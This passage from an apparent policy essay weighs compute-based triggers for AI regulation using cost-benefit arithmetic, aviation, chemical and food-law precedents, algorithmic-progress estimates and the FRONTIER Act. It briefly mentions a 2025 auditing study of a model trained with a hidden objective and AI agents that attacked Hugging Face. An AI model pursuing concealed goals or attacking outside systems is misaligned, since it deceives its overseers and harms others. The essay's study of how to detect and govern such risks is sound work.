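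He adds that people worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are statistically larger. This is a warning for anyone who defends a law on grounds of novelty. A new model deserves more scrutiny if people have less evidence about it, but not just because it seems more alarming than last year's model.

Sunstein calls the weak version of the precautionary principle a truism, useful mainly for answering people who demand certainty before accepting any regulation. It allows a legislature to act but doesn't specify which duty to impose, so a defender of a compute trigger still has to compare costs and benefits.

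### Which duties need which version

Sunstein borrows four precautionary rules from another law professor, Richard Stewart. The mildest allows regulation despite uncertainty. The second is stricter and adds a margin of safety below the level where harm is known or predicted. The third requires the best available technology unless the people behind an activity can show that it poses no appreciable risk, and the fourth prohibits the activity unless they can show this. Sunstein notes that one could add others, such as a rule that requires only disclosure. The duties that a compute trigger might impose also vary in strictness.

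| Duty | What a legislator has to believe | Version of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Notify a regulator of a very large training run | The information is useful even if the model turns out to be harmless | Weak |
| Test the model and report the results | The tests have a reasonable chance of revealing a danger | Weak, unless the developer must also prove the model safe |
| Secure the model's weights | Nobody could undo a theft if a danger came to light later | Weak if the security is cheap for its benefit; stronger if the law demands the best available |
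| Delay release | People will learn enough during the delay to make up for the lost benefits | Weak if the delay ends on a set date; strong if it lasts until the developer proves safety |
| Prohibit release | The possible danger outweighs everything useful the model would do | Strong |

Small changes in wording can move requirements for testing and delay from one version to the other. "Test the model and report the results" is a modest request. "Do not release the model until tests show that it is safe" could amount to a ban, depending on what the developer has to show. Some industries have a clear target. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as broadly acceptable below one in a million per plant-year, and an operator can try to show that its plant meets that limit. No developer could produce a comparable figure for dangers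 that nobody has described, so a regulator that demanded one would have to decide each case at its own discretion.

Fist, Khan and colleagues offer a more practical standard in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They wrote it for the automation of AI research, where they also think nobody knows how serious the risks will be. They say any measure should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely. It should also avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. They would therefore have Congress require disclosures about risk management and incidents, but leave companies to decide how much to publish about the science behind their progress.

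A duty to notify is clearly light enough for novelty alone to justify it, while a prohibition is clearly too burdensome. A duty to test is harder to judge because the value of testing depends on the results.

### When an examination pays for itself

The quality of the tests matters a great deal in the cost-benefit rule for duties. With p again as the chance of a severe danger and H as the cost of the harm, let d be the chance that an examination catches the danger in time to prevent it. Examining a model pays if:

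p × d × H > cost of the examination + average cost of needless delay

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion, the examination costs $5 million, and needless delay costs $20 million on average. Then examination pays if:

p > $25 million ÷ (d × $10 billion)

| Chance that the examination catches the danger (d) | Examination pays if the chance of a severe danger (p) exceeds |
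|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 25% |

A legislator could support the duty while believing that about 99 models in 100 are harmless, provided the tests are good. If the tests miss 99 dangers out of 100, she would have to believe that more than one model in four is severely dangerous to support it, and anyone who believed that would want much more than such weak tests.

This is a problem for the novelty argument because its third and fourth premises are in tension. The argument uses compute to choose which models to examine because tests for the dangers do not yet exist. But without those tests, d is low, and examination is less likely to be worth its cost.

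The conflict is milder in practice, because the same examination can look for both anticipated and unforeseen dangers. Suppose four out of five severe dangers are of a kind that evaluators anticipate, and that evaluators catch half of these and 1 per cent of the rest. On average d is then about 0.4, and examination is worthwhile if p exceeds 0.6 per cent. However, more than 99 per cent of the benefit comes from catching the anticipated dangers. The weaker form of the novelty argument would therefore justify this examination, and the stronger form would add almost nothing.

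Most of the cost in the example comes from delay. If the company could release its model during the examination, the required value of p would fall by four-fifths, to 5 per cent even when d is 0.01. But examiners would then be less likely to catch a danger before it did harm, so d would probably fall too. A cheap duty can be justified at a much lower p. If notification cost $50,000 and had a 1 per cent chance of preventing the harm, its expected benefit would exceed its cost whenever p was above 0.05 per cent.

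The result also depends on H. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, even the poor examination is worth its cost once p exceeds 0.25 per cent. A legislator who accepts a large enough figure for the harm can justify nearly any duty, which is why critics compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager. Paying extra to avoid a catastrophe can still be reasonable. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's average loss is $19.80. A government that shares this preference might accept a duty that fails the simple calculation. To be consistent, it would have to give the same weight to catastrophes that a delayed model could have helped prevent.

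How much a clean result should reassure users also depends on the quality of the tests. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of posing a severe danger, and an examination with a 50 per cent chance of detecting that danger (d = 0.5) finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. If d is 0.01, it falls only to 0.99 per cent. A certificate based on the second examination would give users no good reason to trust the model more.

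### Learning for later models

An examination that finds nothing may still be worthwhile if it helps people examine later models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluators learn enough from the first model to raise d from 0.01 to 0.1 for each of the next nine. Examining all ten costs $250 million. The ten values of d add up to 0.91, so the programme pays if:

p > $250 million ÷ (0.91 × $10 billion) ≈ 2.7%

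That condition is much easier to meet than 25 per cent. It makes the novelty argument strongest for open-ended study, since researchers can expect to learn most from the models least like earlier ones.

The benefit depends on whether the learning happens. If examiners keep their findings secret, or repeat the same standard tests on each model, d stays at 0.01 and the programme still needs p to exceed 25 per cent. A law that relies on learning should therefore require examiners to share their methods with one another, even if they keep sensitive details confidential. It should also give the regulator grounds to end the examinations if several years of them have not made later ones better.

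The value of d for a real model is mostly guesswork, but researchers could begin to measure it by hiding dangers in models and asking others to find them. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to look for anything worrying. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not. This is encouraging, but the teams knew to look for something, and the people who planted the objective had already thought of it. The exercise is also far too small to yield a reliable rate, but it suggests that a law could raise d by guaranteeing examiners deeper access.

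### Three laws that act on novelty

In several other fields, including aviation, chemicals and food, legislators have imposed duties on new products before anyone had shown them to be harmful. The aviation rule is Section 21.16 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*.

| Law | What counts as new | Duty | How a product leaves the regime |
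|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules, Section 21.16 | A novel or unusual design feature that existing safety standards don't adequately cover | Meet special conditions that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes for the product | The FAA certifies the design |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act, Section 5 | A chemical that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) inventory | Notify the EPA at least 90 days before making or importing it, and await the EPA's decision | The company reports that it has started production, and the EPA adds the chemical to the inventory |
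| EU Novel Food Regulation | A food that people in the EU did not eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 | Obtain authorisation, normally after a safety assessment | The European Commission adds the food to a public list |

All three laws require more than an American compute trigger does. A company that has told California about its training run can continue the run, whereas the maker of a new aircraft needs permission before selling it. Under the aviation rule, special conditions must also make the new feature as safe as the existing regulations would require, but AI has no established level of safety for a regulator to match.

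### The Boeing 787's battery

The Boeing 787's battery is a good test of the aviation rule because the FAA recognised the novelty early and described the danger correctly, yet the examination still missed the danger. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter from the US board that investigates transport accidents, gives the history. In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries for the aircraft's main battery and auxiliary power unit. The FAA found that its battery rules did not cover several ways these batteries could fail, so it wrote nine special conditions. One required the design to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure.

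In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer drove a steel nail through one of the eight cells to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke and heated its neighbours, but they did not fail. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay within one cell, and in January 2007 the FAA approved a test plan that did not include a short-circuit test. Boeing and the FAA later testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature.

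On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston, 18 days after the airline had received the aircraft. A short circuit in one cell had spread to others, and investigators found no sign of overcharging. Nine days later a battery failed on another 787 in flight over Japan. Nobody was hurt in either incident, but the Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014) reports that every 787 in the world stayed on the ground for almost four months. The NTSB's final account, *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, faults Boeing for the design and the FAA for missing the deficiency during certification.

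In the failed test, the manufacturer had tested the battery without its normal electrical connection to the aircraft and below its maximum operating temperature. When investigators repeated the nail test at that maximum, the failure spread to every cell. In a comparison of three ways to cause a short circuit, the peak temperature at the same point on the cell ranged from about 240 to 375 degrees Celsius. An AI evaluator could make similar mistakes by testing one copy of a model by itself when the company plans to run a thousand copies with access to tools. OpenAI's experience with the agents that attacked Hugging Face suggests that this difference can matter.

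By 2000, researchers working on electric car batteries had already found that a short circuit could spread from cell to cell, knowledge that would have improved the test. The NTSB thinks the FAA might have recognised the gap if it had consulted them, and recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent experts as early as possible in future cases. For AI, the equivalent would be to bring in experts in the fields where a model might cause harm, as well as experts in testing models.

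One failure can't show how often the process works, and successes are harder to see because nobody writes a long report about a fire that a special condition prevented. The NTSB had judged the certification process sound in 2006, though it wanted the FAA to check the assumptions made in certification against later experience. Still, the battery is a discouraging case for novelty duties, because if examiners can miss a danger that officials have described in writing, they will more often miss one that nobody has described.

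### Noticing that something is new

A rule about novel features works only if someone recognises the feature as novel. Investigators linked MCAS, automated flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to two fatal crashes. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, an international review found that officials should have considered the software novel. Boeing had made it more powerful and let a single sensor trigger it, but had not fully informed the FAA. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the agency appointed independent specialists to assess the redesigned software after the crashes.

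Compute triggers are easier to apply. A company can't easily overlook the fact that its model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and officials can tell that the law applies without understanding the model's design. But a compute threshold can miss an important change that doesn't add much training compute, just as a size threshold for aircraft would have missed MCAS, the flight-control software Boeing added to the 737 MAX. The best rule probably combines a compute threshold with a duty to report major changes in how a developer trains or runs its models.

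Aviation law also imposes a duty that ends with experience. Under rules that allow some new combinations of aircraft and engine to fly routes far from an airport, the manufacturer must track and resolve problems for the first 250,000 engine-hours of the world fleet. Fifty twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach that total in 250 days. For two-engine aircraft, the duty continues until the rate of engine shutdowns in flight is low enough and the FAA finds it stable. If the manufacturer later makes a variant, it may have to track problems only in the systems it changed.

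A law could apply the same idea to AI by requiring close monitoring of a new kind of model for a set amount of use, and after that until the rate of surprising incidents had settled at a low level. This would fit the novelty argument better than a duty that ends when a model passes its tests, because people can notice problems in use that they never thought to test for. The main difficulty is that a developer and a regulator may disagree about which incidents were surprising, whereas engine shutdowns are easy to count.

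Special conditions can last a long time. In 2017 the FAA was still writing them for lithium batteries, including the non-rechargeable ones on the Textron Model 700. It adopted those conditions without first asking for comments, partly because the public had already had chances to comment. The batteries still had special legal status even though the procedure had become routine.

### New chemicals and new foods

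The chemical rule is closer to the duties in American AI laws, since it begins with a notice, but how useful a notice is depends on the information in it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. The law did not require companies to run tests before giving notice, so the EPA often had to predict a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. That method is reasonable for slight variations on familiar chemicals but least reliable for novel ones, whose effects the regulator most needs to know.

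Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and the EPA must now make a finding about each new chemical's risk before production can start. That moved the regime from weak towards strong precaution. Legislators could strengthen an AI law in the same way, without changing its threshold, if they found that developers' reports contained too little to be useful.

EU food law lets experience of safe use replace some of the usual evidence. A traditional food from outside the EU can take a simpler route to the market if a significant number of people in at least one non-EU country have eaten it for 25 years. Regulators could treat a new AI model similarly if it closely resembled one that people had already used widely for some time, though 25 years would be far too long a wait for AI.

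The Commission's treatment of stevia, a sweet plant, shows the drawback of a strong rule. In 2000 it refused to allow the sale of the plant and its dried leaves as a novel food, because the applicant had not provided enough evidence of safety. Nobody had to show that the leaves were dangerous. In 2011, after a fuller assessment, the EU approved sweeteners extracted from the plant. The purified extracts are not the same product as the leaves, so the approval doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake. But consumers went without a sweetener for years until there was enough evidence to approve it. The harmful foods that the law has kept off the market are much harder to count, because nobody got ill from eating them.

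### Huber's criticism

Peter Huber, an American lawyer and engineer, thought that laws of this kind could make people less safe. He argued this in a 1983 law-review article, "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation", and in a shorter essay for general readers, *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983). In the essay, he observes that Congress usually regulates old and new risks differently. For old risks, an agency sets standards and must defend them in court with evidence of harm. For new risks, an agency screens products before sale, and the company must prove that its product is acceptable. The agency can win in court by showing that it doesn't know whether the product is safe.

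Huber argues that stricter rules for new products protect old ones that may be worse. A new product usually replaces an existing one, so banning it reduces risk only if the product people use instead is safer. The FDA banned a type of plastic bottle because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink. He writes that exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of people a year before plastic ones were introduced, but the law did not let the FDA compare the two. The Toxic Substances Control Act also treated new chemicals differently from old ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the EPA began to review new ones in 1979, and Congress did not require the agency to work through the old ones systematically until 2016.

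He thinks legislators prefer this arrangement because its harms are hard to see. Makers and users complain when a regulator removes a familiar product, but when it keeps a new one off the market, the people who would have benefited often never find out.

Huber's criticism applies fully to a licence for new AI models. If a regulator refused to approve a model for customer service, companies would keep using an older one, which might make more mistakes and be easier for criminals to manipulate. The criticism applies less to California's law, which requires reports but does not let officials block a release. A company that only has to report its new model has little reason to keep using an old one.

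Huber's assumption that new products are nearly always safer than those they replace is also doubtful for AI. A new model used to write letters replaces an older model that did the same job, but Mythos Preview replaces nothing when someone uses it to complete a long simulated attack that earlier models failed to finish. The same release can therefore reduce some risks and add others. Huber's remedy, comparing a new product with the products it would replace, works well for uses like letter writing, but like the marginal-risk framework, it can't be applied to a danger that nobody has described.

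Two of his other points are more troubling for a compute trigger. One is that the cost of screening favours large, general products. If tests for a pesticide cost $20 million, a company won't develop one that would earn $19 million, even if it is completely safe. He thought this had led companies to make less specific pesticides and larger nuclear plants. If every model above a threshold needed an expensive examination, a developer might train one enormous general-purpose model instead of several more limited ones, which would work against the purpose of a law meant to guard against unfamiliar abilities. A threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, which would partly offset this effect.

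Strict regulation can also create the fear that seems to justify it. People see that the government treats a product as dangerous, conclude that it must be, and demand stricter rules. The EU's phrase "systemic risk" might have this effect, since it suggests that someone has found the model to be risky, when the law has only presumed so from its training compute. A neutral label, such as "model under initial review", would be more accurate for a duty based on novelty.

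Old models can also pose risks that scrutiny of new ones would miss, such as users' emotional dependence on GPT-4o. Regulators who examined only new models would have examined its replacement, GPT-5. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by reserving only the most expensive duties for new models and requiring developers to report serious incidents involving models of any age.

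## Where the novelty argument would set the threshold and how it would move

A compute threshold usually becomes outdated quickly, and whether it should then rise or fall depends on its purpose. Under the risk-proxy argument, the threshold stands for a fixed level of danger, so it should fall as better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. A threshold meant to mark novelty should instead rise as developers train larger models and researchers come to understand the smaller ones.

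### Two rules that move apart

Suppose the largest training run so far took 10^27 FLOP, and both rules start with a threshold of 10^26. Over the next two years the largest run grows fivefold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year, so that each year a developer needs a third as much compute to reach the same capability. The novelty rule keeps the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, while the risk-proxy rule keeps it at a constant capability:

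novelty rule: 10^26 × 5^2 = 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

risk-proxy rule: 10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The novelty threshold is 225 times the risk-proxy threshold. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler used, the smallest training run covered would cost about $1.75 billion under the novelty rule and $8 million under the risk-proxy rule. A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be far below the novelty threshold but nine times the risk-proxy threshold.

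Heim and Koessler give reasons for both lowering and raising a compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they think it should fall no faster than algorithms improve. If defences improve, a model with the same capability may pose less danger, so the threshold could stay where it is or even rise. They also expect a threshold adopted as a precaution to rise as people learn which models are risky, and the novelty argument would raise it for the same reason.

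Better algorithms make large runs more useful to start-ups and universities, and cheaper chips make them more affordable, so more small organisations cross a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to raise the threshold. But cheaper chips don't change what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do, and the two warn that a regulator who raises it because chips are cheaper is accepting more risk.

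People who want to monitor a known danger have to lower the threshold as the compute needed to produce it falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that, to detect training to a given capability as chips and algorithms improve, treaty inspectors must either monitor a growing share of the world's compute or monitor a large share from the start.

### How fast algorithms improve

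The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, then fitted this relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. Estimates of this yearly factor range from one (no improvement) to 50, largely because k differs between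 the LLaMA families. The LLaMA 3.1 models alone imply a twentyfold improvement, and the two older families imply a four- or fivefold one.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, has the highest estimates. Its author tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. The median rate of improvement was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Some of the trend lines are based on very few models, and the results for single scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

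In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. The author removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold per year and left the median at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the estimates too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference. The author and the critic agreed that threefold per year was too low.

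The post measures catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can match an existing capability with less compute. This is the right measure for a risk-proxy threshold, since a regulator worried about a known dangerous capability needs to know the least compute required to reach it. But catch-up overstates how fast better algorithms advance the frontier if the later models learned from the outputs of earlier ones.

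Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and settles on a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from two to 50. These rates change the worked example a great deal:

| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability | Basis | Risk-proxy threshold after two years (FLOP) | Gap between the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older study of pre-training | 1.1 × 10^25 | 225 times |
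| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 times |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2,500 times |
| 20-fold | Overall estimate in the MIRI post | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10,000 times |
| 60-fold | Weighted average in the MIRI post | 2.8 × 10^22 | 90,000 times |

At the 60-fold rate, the threshold would fall below the 10^23 FLOP that the EU uses to identify general-purpose models. A run that size would cost about $20,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, and no agency could examine every such model. Even at the tenfold rate, the smallest covered run would cost $700,000. A risk-proxy threshold that keeps up with progress this fast soon stops working as a filter, and governments would have to rely more on defences against the danger.

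A single yearly rate may also be misleading, because the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the run. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Both runs were more than 300 million times smaller than one at the EU's threshold of 10^25, so they shouldn't be used to estimate a rate for frontier models. But if some methods work best at large scale, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also suggests, the abilities they produce should appear first in large runs. That would support the novelty argument, although the reasoning method behind GPT-5 is a counterexample.

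### What a novelty threshold should follow

Under the novelty argument, the threshold should depend on the largest model that people have studied well, and a tenth of the largest run is only a convenient substitute for that. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a tenth of today's record equals the record of about 17 months ago, so researchers have had about 17 months to study models of that size before the law exempts new ones. If growth slowed to twofold a year, they would have 40 months.

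The substitute fails when one company makes a sudden jump. If a company trains a model with ten times the compute of any before it, a threshold set at a tenth of the record immediately rises to the previous record. The duties then no longer apply to new models just below that level, though nobody has learned anything more about them.

A regulator could avoid this with a time lag, setting the threshold at the largest run completed at least a year ago and raising it only after outside researchers had examined the model from that run. In the worked example, the starting threshold would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used in the largest run overall.

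Better algorithms also affect this rule, because a model trained with last year's record compute and this year's methods may have abilities that last year's model lacked. One correction is to compare models by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If methods improve threefold, a developer can match last year's record with a third of the compute, so the threshold should fall from 2 × 10^26 to 6.7 × 10^25. If they improve 20-fold, it should fall to 10^25.

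Steady algorithmic progress therefore lowers a novelty threshold but doesn't stop it from rising. A year later, both the record and the threshold are five times larger. The threshold would stop rising only if the largest runs stopped growing. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure, and an interval from two to 200 illustrates the difficulty. A legislature would probably do better to set the threshold well below the record than to attempt a precise correction.

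The models of 2025 offer a rough test of a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. On Epoch's compute estimates, Grok 3 would have put the threshold at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in February. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later, used 3.3 × 10^25 and would have fallen just below it. Grok 4 would have raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in July, and GPT-5 would have exceeded it in August with 6.6 × 10^25. The relative rule would have covered the most capable model of that summer, which the American threshold of 10^26 probably would have missed. Both margins are well within the error of the estimates, and both results depend on a competitor's decisions. If xAI had trained Grok 4 with twice as much compute, GPT-5 would have been exempt.

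Nobody outside the companies could calculate such a threshold for 2026, because no compute figures are public for the leading closed models. A regulator would need confidential notice of every very large run, and would then need to publish the threshold so that developers could plan. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a version in which the regulator fixes the reference model for three months at a time. Developers would also need to know that the rule in force when a run begins will apply until it ends.

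### How many models each rule would cover

In the same forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning compared how many models fixed and frontier-relative thresholds would cover. They projected that the amount of compute the world devotes to AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and estimated the share that will go to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

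Their totals for fixed thresholds are cumulative, but those for frontier-relative thresholds count only each year's new models. The table's annual figures for fixed thresholds are approximate because they are differences between consecutive years' median totals.

| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run, or above it |
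|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

Over the four years, the frontier-relative threshold covers about 60 models and the fixed threshold of 10^26 covers 81, a smaller difference than the growth of the largest runs might suggest. The relative threshold covers more models in 2025 because a tenth of that year's largest run was below 10^26. By 2028 the fixed threshold covers more than twice as many new models a year as the relative one, and the gap is still widening.

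These numbers matter because examining each model takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its main test suite on a model. At that rate, one team could test 15 models in 15 to 30 weeks, but 48 models would take roughly one to two years, and by then another year's models would need testing.

The stable count of about 15 is uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for 2028 is 7 to 35, and the actual numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. Kumar and Manning checked their method against those four years and every result fell within their intervals, but they had fitted the method to the same years. They also relied on a database of notable models, so they probably undercount models well below the frontier. The forecast omits models that companies train but never release.

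### How the laws can change their thresholds

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the original law. Under the article, as Heim and Koessler quote it, the Commission is to consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that thresholds "reflect the state of the art". The mention of algorithms suggests lowering the threshold, while the mention of the state of the art suggests raising it. Heim and Koessler favour the second reading because the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They also think the reference to hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, since more efficient chips change only who can afford a training run. The act doesn't direct the Commission to consider what people have learned about the models, which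 is the main reason to change the threshold under the novelty argument.

The EU's exit route also fits the novelty argument poorly. Under Article 52(2), a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If novelty were the reason for the duties, they would normally end for a whole class of models once people understood that class. Instead, a provider whose model resembles 50 others would have to present its own case, unless the Commission raised the threshold for everyone.

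Under California's SB 53, a state department reviews definitions such as "frontier model" each year and recommends whether to update them, but legislators must pass an amendment to make any change. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can change the threshold itself. It wants Congress to direct the federal centre that tests AI models to develop a dynamic definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would serve the risk-proxy argument better than the novelty argument.

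The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an under secretary of commerce raise the compute threshold of 10^26 but never lower it. The under secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

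A power only to raise the threshold suits the novelty argument, but the bill ties that power to a test that treats compute as a proxy for risk. The under secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms made models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous, meeting that test would require a lower threshold, which only Congress could set.

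The review timetable is also slow for a rule meant to follow the frontier. If the under secretary set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, and the largest run grew fivefold a year, the threshold would be 1/250 of the largest run by the next required review. The bill allows more frequent reviews but doesn't require them.

### When duties should begin

A new danger can appear while a model is still in training or while only its developer is using it. Suppose a company plans a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP at a steady speed, then uses the model internally for 90 days before releasing it. Duties based on planned compute begin on the first day, those based on the running count begin on day 10, when it passes 10^26 FLOP, and those tied to release begin after day 190. For a run planned to end just above 10^26 FLOP, a rule based on the running count would take effect only as training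 finished, so planned compute is the better basis for early duties.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a model's abilities are hardest to assess during training, which is also when dangerous properties are likely to arise. This limits what a law can sensibly require at that stage. A company can notify the regulator, secure the model's weights and keep records from the first day of training, but a thorough examination has to wait for a version stable enough to test. The examination should still happen before employees use the model widely, because they may give it access to the company's code and computers.

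EU duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the market, so most of them may not apply to a model kept inside the company. A provider may have to notify the Commission before release, though, because notice is due within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The American state laws cover a developer from the start of a large training run but require the transparency report only at release.

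The FRONTIER Act would go further for the bigger companies, requiring them to decide, under a published safety framework, whether a model was safe enough to use internally as well as to release. They would also send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The Hugging Face attack lasted only a few days, so these summaries would help officials understand a new kind of behaviour more than they would help anyone stop it.

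### Triggers based on the developer

Some lawmakers and scholars would attach duties to the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated that five to ten American companies were working at the frontier.

They argue that training compute will become harder to define. Suppose a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. A legislator would have to decide whether some of the first model's compute counts towards the second's total. Training compute is also hard to define for a model that keeps learning after release, because using the model also trains it. A spending trigger avoids both problems, although accountants would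 have to decide which expenses count as AI research.

Some risks also have little to do with any one model's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company that fails to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, and a system of hundreds of small models working together. In each case a compute trigger might not apply, but a company-wide rule would. Their proposal would have covered OpenAI when it released GPT-5, whatever that model's training compute.

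The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Every tier starts with the compute threshold, and revenue and spending over the previous 36 months determine which heavier duties apply.

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Who is in it | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
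| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Safety framework; yearly audit; registration; summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with reports at least every six months |

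Scott Franklin, who sponsors the bill with Rep. Jay Obernolte, says in a statement from Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research spending limits the bill to a handful of companies. That is true only of the heavier duties, because the lightest tier has no spending test. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praises the spending test for covering laboratories with modest revenue and large budgets. It would cover more of them than the state laws' revenue test of $500 million a year. But the bill requires both revenue and spending, so a company with no revenue would stay in the lightest tier even if it spent $20 billion. Such a company might be training the least familiar model, and the novelty argument gives no reason to exempt it from the heavier duties.

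A developer-based trigger suits the novelty argument for duties that should cover a company's whole operation, such as monitoring internal use and reporting surprising behaviour. It applies before any particular model exists, and it covers a new method that a large company tries first on a small model. It would miss a small company with a new method, but so would most compute triggers.

A spending threshold works less well for deciding which models to examine closely, because a company's spending doesn't show whether its latest model is unlike earlier ones. A company that spent $1 billion a year retraining familiar models would remain covered for as long as it kept spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combining the two approaches, and describe laws in which a property of a model triggers duties for the whole company. A law could also do the reverse, using spending to decide which companies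 a regulator watches and a comparison with the largest well-studied model to decide which of their models get an expensive examination.
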